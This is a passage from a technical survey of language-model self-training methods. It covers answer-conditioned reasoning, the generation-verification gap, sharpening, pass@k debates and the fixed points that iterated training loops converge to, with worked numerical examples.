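RAVR uses one model with two prompts, one containing only the question and the other adding the answer and an instruction to write a first-person monologue that works through the problem as if for the first time. The reasoning written with the answer is rewarded only if it makes the correct answer more probable than the model's question-only reasoning does on average. A KL penalty pulls the distributions of reasoning under the two prompts closer together, and the model also keeps training on questions without answers.

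Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning (CoVRL) also uses one model, which is shown the answer before reasoning in a random half of cases. When shown the answer, the model writes it first and the reasoning after it, much as BoLT's posterior mode writes a thought after its chunk. Importance weights adjust the update to fit an equal mixture of the two distributions, with and without the answer. Showing the answer half the time worked best. Showing it 90% of the time did somewhat worse because of the mismatch, and showing it 10% of the time did worse still.

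The table gives average scores in per cent. The models and tests differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Model and tests | Before training | Main comparison | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational method of Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, five mathematics tests | 21.4 | 51.4 (fine-tuning on the same data) | 55.7 |
| RAVR | Qwen3-1.7B, six mixed tests | 37.2 | 43.5 (GRPO) | 44.8 |
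| CoVRL | Qwen2.5-7B, nine mixed tests | 37.8 | 47.9 (best rival without an external verifier) | 50.2 |

Most of each improvement over the untrained model also appears in the comparison run. For example, CoVRL gains 12.4 points and its best rival gains 10.1, so the new sampling scheme adds 2.3. The first row is only partly a self-training result, because Zhou and colleagues ran a single round and their data included long solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. The answer was still clearly useful, since hiding it from the copy of the model that wrote the new solutions lowered the score from 55.7% to 48.2%, below plain fine-tuning.

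RAVR gives the best evidence that showing a model the answer reduces the number of samples needed in training. With eight samples per question, it matched or exceeded GRPO with 24 on two general tests. CoVRL also shows that the known answer need not be checkable by a program. It rewards reasoning according to the probability that the model then gives to the reference answer. Wen and colleagues used it to train a model only on non-mathematical questions, yet the model's average score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 44.7% to 66.3%.

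### Right answers from unsound reasoning

All these methods judge reasoning by its final answer. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-J's correct answers on CommonsenseQA often came with reasoning that didn't justify them. A typical solution consisted only of a statement that the answer must have a certain property and an assertion that the chosen option had it. On a five-option question, a random guess is correct, and so passes the filter, a fifth of the time.

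The proportion of accepted solutions that are unsound depends strongly on the question's difficulty. Suppose sound reasoning is always right and unsound reasoning is right 20% of the time. If half of the attempts at a question are sound, 60% of all attempts pass, and one in six of those is unsound. If only 5% are sound on a harder question, 24% pass, and nearly four in five of those are unsound. With open-ended numerical answers, where unsound reasoning might succeed 1% of the time, the proportion on the harder question falls to about one in six. The remedies for neglecting hard questions therefore give more weight to the questions whose accepted solutions are least reliable.

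Repeated rounds partly correct this. Guessing fails on most questions, so if the model chooses between guessing and reasoning in the same way on every question, one exact round multiplies the odds in favour of sound reasoning by five. The correction works only if a bad habit gives wrong answers on other training questions.

This may be why unsound solutions have not prevented progress. Phan and colleagues saw unsound reasoning behind some of TRICE's correct answers, but accuracy still improved on most tasks. They suggest that PaLM 2 wrote good reasoning more often from the start than GPT-J did. However, they did not formally evaluate the reasoning, and a test that scores only final answers can't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

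Few papers measure how often rationalisation produces flawed reasoning. Singh and colleagues report that it substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, but give no figure. Lin and colleagues gave a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters the answers to 50 hard questions that it had failed in all eight attempts. Using strict criteria, GPT-5 judged the resulting reasoning coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer in just over half of the cases. Supplying the answer can therefore turn many unsolved questions into usable training material. However, with only 50 questions, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the judge was itself a language model.

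People's preferences are a weaker measure, because an explanation can be convincing without being sound. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to prefer the STaR explanation to the earlier one. They also preferred STaR's explanations to human-written ones, which Zelikman and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

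Attempts to remove unsound reasoning have mostly changed how the model samples. STaR's greedy decoding avoids low-probability reasoning, and ReST-EM drops rationalisation, but both methods lose hard questions as a result. RAVR's instructions and reward discourage the model from merely restating the answer, though the reward still depends only on how probable the reasoning makes that answer. Checking each step would filter the reasoning directly, but it would again require costly human judgement or another model that can reliably tell a sound step from a merely plausible one.

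## Where the improvement comes from

An answer key adds outside information in every round, so it is unsurprising that models improve with one. Improvement is harder to explain when the model writes and judges all its own training data. The simplest self-training loop, in which a model trains on its own output without any selection, gives a baseline for the others.

### Exact imitation changes nothing

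Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives to a text y. A new model, q, trains on unlimited, unfiltered samples from the old one, so training maximises the average of log q(y) over texts drawn from p. Adding and subtracting log p(y) gives

E_p[log q(y)] = E_p[log p(y)] − KL(p || q)

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is smallest when q equals p, so the best q is p. If the old model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, 60% of the training samples are correct, and the model that fits them best is also correct 60% of the time.

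Continuing to train the old model does not help either. Each sample pushes the parameters in the direction that makes that sample more probable, which is the slope of log p(y). Averaged over the model's own samples, these pushes cancel, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ_y p(y) · slope of log p(y) = Σ_y slope of p(y) = slope of 1 = 0

With a finite number of samples, the pushes do not cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that there is no reason to expect such a movement to improve the model. It could also do harm or make no difference.

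A model can therefore improve only if at least one of these conditions does not hold. In the earlier example, where a model improved at programming by training on its own unchecked solutions, the altered sampling settings were the departure from these conditions.

### What the information argument leaves out

A more general argument seems to rule out improvement even with selection. It has four premises:

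1. Everything the old model contains about the world came from its training data.
2. Its samples depend on the world only through the model, apart from random numbers that carry no information.
3. The new model depends only on the old model and those samples.
4. Processing cannot add information. If Z is computed from Y alone, Z carries no more information about X than Y does. This is the data-processing inequality.

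So the new model contains no more information about the world than the old one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. But the new model may still perform better if the old one didn't make full use of the information it had.

For example, the number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, so working out that they are 89 and 97 adds no information in this technical sense. The calculation still takes work, but a model that has learned the result can answer at once. Self-training can store the results of long computations in a model's parameters in the same way. Huang and colleagues therefore describe self-improvement as computational rather than statistical. Zenil and colleagues, who are much more sceptical about self-improvement, agree that the inequality sets only an upper limit, and that limited learners can differ in how much of the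 available information they can use.

The third premise is also false for loops that use outside information, such as BoLT, which uses human-written passages, and STaR, which uses an answer key. A loop called "self-improvement" may still use outside information, because Yang and colleagues apply the term to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even one with outside verifiers or teacher models.

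Outside sources can provide very different amounts of information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most 1 bit on average, a maximum reached only when the model is right half the time. If the model is right 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. A human-written sentence to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits, although much of that may be wording that is useful nowhere else.

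All four premises hold when the model selects samples using its own judgement. The selection can still change the model, because the new model trains on filtered samples from p. Whether this improves the model depends on whether its judgement favours better outputs.

### Sharpening

Sharpening moves probability towards outputs to which the model already gives high scores. Huang and colleagues study it using a "self-reward", a score that the model computes without outside feedback. Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

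A model can gain from finding its own most probable response because, although calculating the probability of a given response is easy, finding the most probable one is computationally intractable in the worst case. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can miss it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 0.2. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that full response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses A, so it can only produce a response with a probability of 0.2.

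Let y*(x) be the most probable response to a prompt x under the original model. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

Pr_x[ new model's probability of y*(x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model must give y*(x) at least 90% probability on at least 95% of prompts. Any probability above 50% guarantees that greedy decoding finds y*(x).

One way to sharpen a model is to sample N responses to each prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on the results. This works only if the most probable response turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how hard that is with a coverage coefficient:

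C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y*(x) | x)

If y*(x) has a probability of 1 in 20, it takes 20 samples on average to see it once. C is the average of this number over all prompts, so a few prompts where y*(x) is rare can dominate it. For example, if 99 prompts need 10 samples each and one needs 10,000, C is about 110.

Their guarantee covers n prompts, with N equal to N* × log(2/δ) samples for each. Up to a constant factor, the share of prompts on which sharpening fails is at most

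log(M/ρ) / (δ · n) + C / N*

Here M is the number of models that training could produce, and ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term comes from having too few prompts to learn from, and the second from having too few samples to find the best response. Halving both takes twice as many prompts and twice as many samples per prompt, or four times as many samples in total. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities can do much better in the worst case, unless it varies the number of samples from prompt to prompt.

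Reinforcement learning can sharpen a model too. If the reward is the original model's log-probability of a response, and a KL penalty of weight β keeps the new model close to the original, the best new distribution is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), where p is the response's original probability. With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. A version that explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage, but the proof requires extra structure in the model, such as a simple linear form.

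These theorems guarantee that the model becomes sharper, but not that it becomes more accurate. Huang and colleagues tested accuracy separately, on seven models and six tasks, by choosing the most probable of 50 responses. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some. It failed when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide to correctness, or when the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

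Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the selected responses. Compared with the original model's greedy decoding, accuracy rose by a relative 19% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K. A Mistral model gained 9% on MATH, with a large margin of error. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked combinations of model and task where selection had worked well and reported the best point in each training run. Still, the results show that fine-tuning can give a model the benefit of sampling 50 responses when it generates only one.

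### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge its outputs by reading them and grading them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much this helps. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's outputs, such as its accuracy, and let w be the weight that a verifier g gives to each output. Reweighting the outputs produces a new distribution, f[w], and the generation-verification gap is

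gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its own check accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It then accepts 56% of all answers, of which 57% are right, so the gap is 17 points. For a single question, the formula is equivalent to

gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

where u is the true quality of each output. Only the covariance can make the gap positive, so a strict verifier is no better than a lenient one unless its verdicts track the truth. The gain that Lin and colleagues derived for showing a model the answer, Var(s)/μ, is the special case in which the weight is the true chance of success.

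An accurate model has little room for a large gap, so Song and colleagues also divide each question's gap by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, this relative gap is 17/60, or about 28%. They measured both quantities on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 responses per question. When the models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap on mathematics rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In the smallest models, most ways of checking produced no gap.

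Experiments that used different models to generate and check outputs help explain this. Stronger verifiers increased the gap, while stronger generators reduced it because their remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A larger model that checks its own outputs is therefore a better verifier but has a harder task.

The gap nearly vanished on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The largest Qwen model tested there answered 41% correctly, but no model gained even one percentage point by checking its own answers. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the right answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is in theory far easier than solving, only the largest models benefited. One Qwen model with 72 billion parameters went from 9% to 26%, while versions with 7 billion or fewer gained nothing because they couldn't carry out the check.

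Song and colleagues also repeated the loop on GSM8K, with four Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. After the first round, the two smaller models' accuracy had risen by more than the gap could explain. The extra gain came from learning to write answers in the format the test required, so a higher score does not always mean better reasoning. The next section discusses how a model's ability to solve and its ability to judge both change during training.

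Combining different checks made the gap somewhat larger, although all the checks came from the same model. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and the gap was 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

### A self-written solution as a hint

In On-Policy Self-Training, Sick and colleagues gave a Gemma model only topic names. A student copy of the model learns from a teacher copy that also sees the model's own solution. To test more closely where the gain comes from, they varied what the teacher saw and measured accuracy on MMLU, where the model scored 37.5% before self-training.

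| What the teacher saw besides the question | MMLU score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 | 3.1 |
| A solution to a different question on the same topic | 40.2 | 2.7 |
| The answer to this question | 44.6 | 7.1 |
| The reasoning for this question | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| Both | 47.7 | 10.2 |

About 70% of the gain therefore depended on information about the specific question. A solution to a different question helped no more than having no solution, so a longer prompt or a reminder of the topic doesn't explain the result. Sick and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3 points came from averaging the teacher's parameters over recent versions of the student, which makes the teacher slightly more accurate than the student.

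Using the solutions as hints also worked much better than imitating them. Fine-tuning on the same generated solutions gained 0.8 points, and rewarding agreement with their answers lost 0.2. When Sick and colleagues switched off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the model trained on hints still gained 3.3 points, while the fine-tuned model lost 4.4. A teacher can partly ignore an implausible hint, whereas fine-tuning treats every token as correct.

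The teacher resembles the posterior in an E-step, since it reasons from the question together with something that narrows down the good answers. In BoLT, however, that something is text a person wrote, and here the model wrote it. This matters in theory. Let h be a hint that the model generates for a question x, and y an attempt at the question. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, averaging the teacher's distribution over all hints would give

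Σ_h p(h | x) · p(y | x, h) = p(y | x)

which is what the student would write anyway. A student that learned this average would not change. With human text the average need not return to the starting point, as the two-thought example showed.

The gain with self-written hints must therefore come from the filters, from a training objective that favours the teacher's most likely tokens, or from inconsistency in the model itself. Inconsistency is very plausible, because Gemma scored 37.5% on MMLU when it had to answer immediately but 69.9% when it could reason first. Training raised the first score by 10.2 points and the second by only 1.2, so on MMLU the model mostly learned to give immediately some of the answers it could already reach by reasoning. Its score on GSM8K, where it could also reason first, rose by 8.2 points, so the benefit was not limited to immediate answers. Sick and colleagues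 state as a limitation that their method can only amplify existing knowledge.

### New ability, or more reliable use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether the same limit applies to reinforcement learning with correct answers. Much of the debate concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

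Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%, but average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger teacher's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts.

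At large k, the base model may reach correct answers by lucky guesses. To check this, Yue and colleagues read its successful solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Their evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's reasoning is weaker, because their analysis of probabilities used only two problems.

The crossover still appears in newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) splits the gains of 20 trained models into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, where only the base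 model succeeded, the third part never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

A base model can be capable of producing a correct solution that isn't its most probable output. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sharpened a small Qwen3 base model by sampling in proportion to the fourth power of its probabilities. This helped a little on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder competition, although the sampler also left more responses unfinished. They then generated responses with the base model, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1 on AIME. The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the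 problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model, so accuracy can improve with less loss of variety than training usually causes.

The opposing side argues that longer training or better-chosen tasks can produce new ability. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. Yang's analysis weakens this claim for one later model, ProRL v2, because all of its gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing answers within that limit. But Yang tested only mathematics and physics, so the analysis does not rule out new strategies in other tasks.

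Controlled experiments give the best evidence for new ability, because the experimenters know what the model saw in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, as STaR and ReST-EM do, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then handled longer lists of numbers and solution structures absent from training.

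A simple calculation shows how both sides can be partly right. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but before it, no realistic number of attempts would have shown that the model could solve the whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable parts can build chains of reasoning that the base model never produced.

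It is less clear whether a model must already know how to combine the parts. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can teach this, and counts the combinations as new skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems joined in pairs scored 69.4% on problems joined in threes, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, it brought no improvement, even when the model had each skill separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems requiring a new strategy.

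The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. This fits most of these results, but it is hard to predict outcomes with it unless there is an independent way to find that limit.

Most of the evidence for new ability comes from training with correct answers, so it does not apply to a model that judges itself. Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds of self-training in which the model checked its own answers, and found that pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

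## What repeated training converges to

A self-training loop converges if its rounds change the model less and less, until another round leaves it unchanged. The model is then at a fixed point, but it can still be wrong. This can happen even with EM, which guarantees that the likelihood never falls. A loop can have several fixed points, and the starting model determines which one it reaches.

### Two errors that cancel

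*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses a miniature version of STaR. In its smallest example, a solution has two steps, and each step has two possible results, one right and one wrong. A second mistake undoes the first, so the final answer is right if both steps are right or both are wrong. The loop keeps all solutions with a right final answer and fits the next model to them exactly.

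Suppose the model gets each step right with probability 0.6. Both steps are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so the filter keeps 52% of the solutions. Of those, 0.36 / 0.52 = 69% have two right steps, so the next model gets each step right 69% of the time. Each round squares the odds that a step is right.

| Rounds completed | Step accuracy, starting at 60% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 40% | Final-answer accuracy, starting at 60% or 40% |
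|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% | 31% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% | 16% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 50% | 4% | 93% |

A model that starts at 50% stays there, because right and wrong steps are equally common among the accepted solutions. A model that starts at 40% moves towards always making two errors that cancel. Its final answers improve exactly as fast as those of the model that started at 60%, so a developer who looked only at final answers could not distinguish them. The 40% column extends the example of Chang and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that no step starts below chance.

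The theorem itself covers any number of steps, with M possible results at each. It writes the accuracy of a step as

step accuracy = 1/M + (1 − 1/M) · δ

so that δ is 0 for random guessing and approaches 1 for perfect steps. If every step starts with δ above 0, every δ rises in every round and approaches 1, and solutions with wrong steps gradually disappear from the training data. If exactly one step starts at chance, the others pull it up. If two or more start at chance, no step ever improves.

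For the two-step example, the rule is

new δ for both steps = (δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁δ₂)

With step accuracies of 50% and 60%, one round of training brings both to 60%. The same formula applies when one step starts below chance. Accuracies of 40% and 70% both become 61%, so a reliable step can raise an unreliable one above 50%. Repeated training converges to correct steps whenever the two starting accuracies average more than 50%.

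The theorem requires each step to beat chance, which with 64 possible results means being right only a little more than 1.6% of the time. But it also assumes that wrong steps are spread evenly over the other 63 results, and language models tend to repeat particular mistakes. Suppose a model takes the right step 40% of the time and one particular wrong step the other 60%, and tends to follow that wrong step with a matching error that cancels it. The 40% column of the table then applies, even though 40% is far above chance.

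Chang and colleagues tested the theory on three small language models, with tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary in three steps. To meet the theory's assumptions, they reset the weights, trained the models on solutions with chosen error rates, and let them see only the previous step. Final accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the models produced the most common steps more often than those steps appeared in the training data. When two steps started at chance, accuracy rose somewhat, contrary to the theorem, but never came close to perfect. These experiments check the theory's calculations but can't show how often a pretrained model starts on the wrong side of the dividing line.

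### More correct solutions, then a ceiling

Models trained repeatedly on their own correct solutions tend to improve for several rounds and then stall. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the stall to the limited number of solutions that pass the correctness filter.

In their model, each round samples one solution to each of n questions, and an error-free verifier discards the wrong ones. A model with accuracy x therefore keeps about m = n · x solutions. With high probability, the next model's accuracy is at least

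1 − γ − A / √m

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does much worse than its average, and A grows slowly with the number of different models that training could produce. The full formula also lowers m slightly to allow for an unlucky round with few correct solutions. The proof assumes that training can represent the filtered solutions exactly and that γ stays the same as the model changes.

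If γ = 0.05 and there are enough questions to make A / √n equal to 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy after a round is 0.95 − 0.2/√x, ignoring the allowance for bad luck. From a start of 10%, the guarantee rises to 32%, 60%, 69% and 71% over four rounds, then levels off just above 71%. The early jumps are large because a better model keeps many more solutions, which makes the next model better. The gains then shrink because the number of accepted solutions can't exceed the number of questions.

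In the example, the guarantee does not apply to a model that starts below about 5%, because it keeps too few solutions. Using four times as many questions lowers this threshold to about 1% and raises the ceiling to 84%. The ceiling stays below 1 − γ, so more data cannot make up for questions the model hardly ever solves.

These numbers are lower bounds rather than forecasts. In the first example, the theory no longer guarantees that a model starting at 80% will improve, but the model won't necessarily get worse. The formula is hard to apply to a real model because nobody knows A. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of models training can realistically reach is fairly small, but their evidence is indirect. The theory is most useful for explaining why gains come quickly and then fade, and why very hard questions make a poor starting point.

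Beginning with easier questions can help because a weak model gets more of them right and so has more correct answers to learn from. The model has then improved by the time it trains on the hard questions. Liu and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for this order than for a fixed mixture of questions, provided that the difficulty levels are moderately far apart, there are enough questions and the starting model is good enough.

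### Growing certain of its own answers

When a model scores its own answers, repeated training can converge without any check that the answers are correct. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop whose reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to a response. The loop repeats the sharpening that Huang and colleagues analysed for a single round, updating the reward each time.

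In the previous section's example, one exact round turned probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. A second round gives 94%, 6% and 0.1%. The order of the answers never changes, so the loop converges to complete certainty in whichever answer was most probable at the start. If the second answer was correct, two rounds have cut its probability from 30% to 6%.

Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee for training with limited samples. Let κ be the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the starting model's top answer, which is the coverage coefficient from the previous section. After one round with n samples, there are cases in which no method can avoid leaving the model unsure of its top answer on a share of prompts of order √(κ/n). After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of order

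1 / (g · δ · √n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the log-probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up is always at least g, and c is the lowest probability that any prompt's top answer has in any round. Only the second term in the square brackets depends on κ, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

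The formula supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term never exceeds the first. More rounds can therefore at most halve the quantity in square brackets. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ = 25, it falls from 15 to 11.5 and then 10.5, and can never go below 10. A model that is very unsure about even a few prompts has a small c, and more rounds don't reduce the first term.

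Like the single-round theorems, the guarantee is about confidence, not correctness. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as making the model consistent with itself rather than fitting it to people's true preferences.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where such a loop will level off. They describe a model by two numbers. The solver's uncertainty, S, is the average negative log-probability of a response that the model samples. The verifier's uncertainty, V, is the same average for the response that the model picks out of several, after discarding those to which it gave low marks. The difference G = S − V is a version of the generation-verification gap, and they assume that it drives both kinds of improvement:

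rate of change of S = −α · (kG − b)

rate of change of V = −β · (kG − b)

If the solver improves faster than the verifier, so that α is greater than β, the gap shrinks exponentially to a limit of b/k. The total fall in the solver's uncertainty is then

α / (α − β) × (initial gap − final gap)

Suppose the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. If the verifier does not improve, the solver's uncertainty falls by 0.20. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver's uncertainty falls by 0.40, because the verifier's also falls by 0.20. The ceiling depends on the assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier (α > β). If both improved at the same rate, the gap would never close and the equations would predict no levelling off.

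Sun and colleagues ran ten epochs of self-training on four small models from the Phi and Llama families. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. A good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, since an exponential curve can fit almost any series that falls steeply and then flattens. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning it describes the pattern without deriving it from how neural networks learn.

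A more demanding test of the equations is to replace some of the model's chosen responses with responses from a stronger model. According to the equations, the final result should depend on the number of replacements and hardly at all on their timing. Sun and colleagues used responses from DeepSeek-V3 in the first epoch, in the eighth, or spread evenly over training. On three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the best and worst schedules differed by about one point or less. On the fourth, early use beat late use by 2.2 points, so the prediction holds only roughly. Using DeepSeek-V3's responses raised scores by at most 3.4 points and slightly lowered one score.

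### Convergence to the verifier

An outside verifier gives repeated training a target that doesn't come from the model itself. But the verifier may be biased, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simple setting the model ends up with the same bias.

Yi and colleagues use linear regression, which estimates coefficients θ* from noisy data. The first estimate comes from a small amount of real data. In each round, the current estimate is used to generate new data, a verifier accepts or rejects each point, and a new estimate is fitted to the accepted points alone. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts points close enough to what θ_c predicts. They call θ_c the centre of the verifier's knowledge.

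A single number is enough to show the effect. Suppose the true value is 10, the first estimate is 7 and the verifier's centre is 11. The model generates values scattered around 7, and the verifier rejects more of the low ones than the high ones, so the average of the accepted values is above 7. If each round halves the distance to 11, the estimates are:

| Rounds completed | Estimate | Distance from the verifier's centre (11) | Error (distance from 10) |
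|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Many | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate improves, passes the true value and then gets worse. It stops at 11 because the verifier then rejects equally many values on either side, so the average stops changing. The final error of 1 is smaller than the original error of 3, but if the first estimate had been 9.5, the loop would have doubled the error from 0.5 to 1.

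In general, the expected squared distance between the estimate after k rounds, θ_k, and the verifier's centre satisfies

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise

where ρ is less than 1. The noise vanishes in the limit if the number of accepted points keeps growing from round to round. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up. The theorem even assumes that the truth lies within the range of values that the verifier considers possible. The loop still goes to the centre of that range, because accepting and rejecting points reveals nothing about where in the range the truth lies.

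The early gains come from filtering, which removes some of the noise in an estimate made from little data but also adds some of the verifier's bias. One round helps if the noise it removes outweighs the bias it adds, and if there are enough accepted points to keep the new sampling noise small. With each round, less noise is left to remove, while the bias accumulates.

Yi and colleagues first checked this on simulated data with eight coefficients. With a biased verifier, the estimate moved to the verifier's centre over 60 rounds, while an unbiased verifier kept reducing the error.

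They then trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network, the verifier, scored the generator's images for realism, and they kept the best 10% for each digit. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. With the strongest verifier, the best FID was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images became much worse. The strongest verifier had also trained on 60,000 real images, so the loop was passing what it had learned from them to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, which stopped early or reversed.

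The language test used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and a filter kept the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on unseen articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. These results match the predicted gains and plateau, but they don't test convergence to a biased verifier, because the filter compared every summary with a human reference. The evidence for a later decline comes from the regression and from the image generators with weak verifiers.

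In linear regression, every error is a distance from one true set of coefficients. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model. A language model's verifier need not have a single centre either. For example, an answer key accepts every correct solution, however it is written, so repeated training may converge to any mixture of those solutions.

### Convergence to the prior

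Without a verifier, the regression loop has no systematic tendency toward particular coefficients, because ordinary regression favours none over others before it sees the data. Most learners do have such preferences, which can determine the outcome in a chain of learners. Researchers who study the evolution of language call this process iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the speech of someone who learned it the same way.

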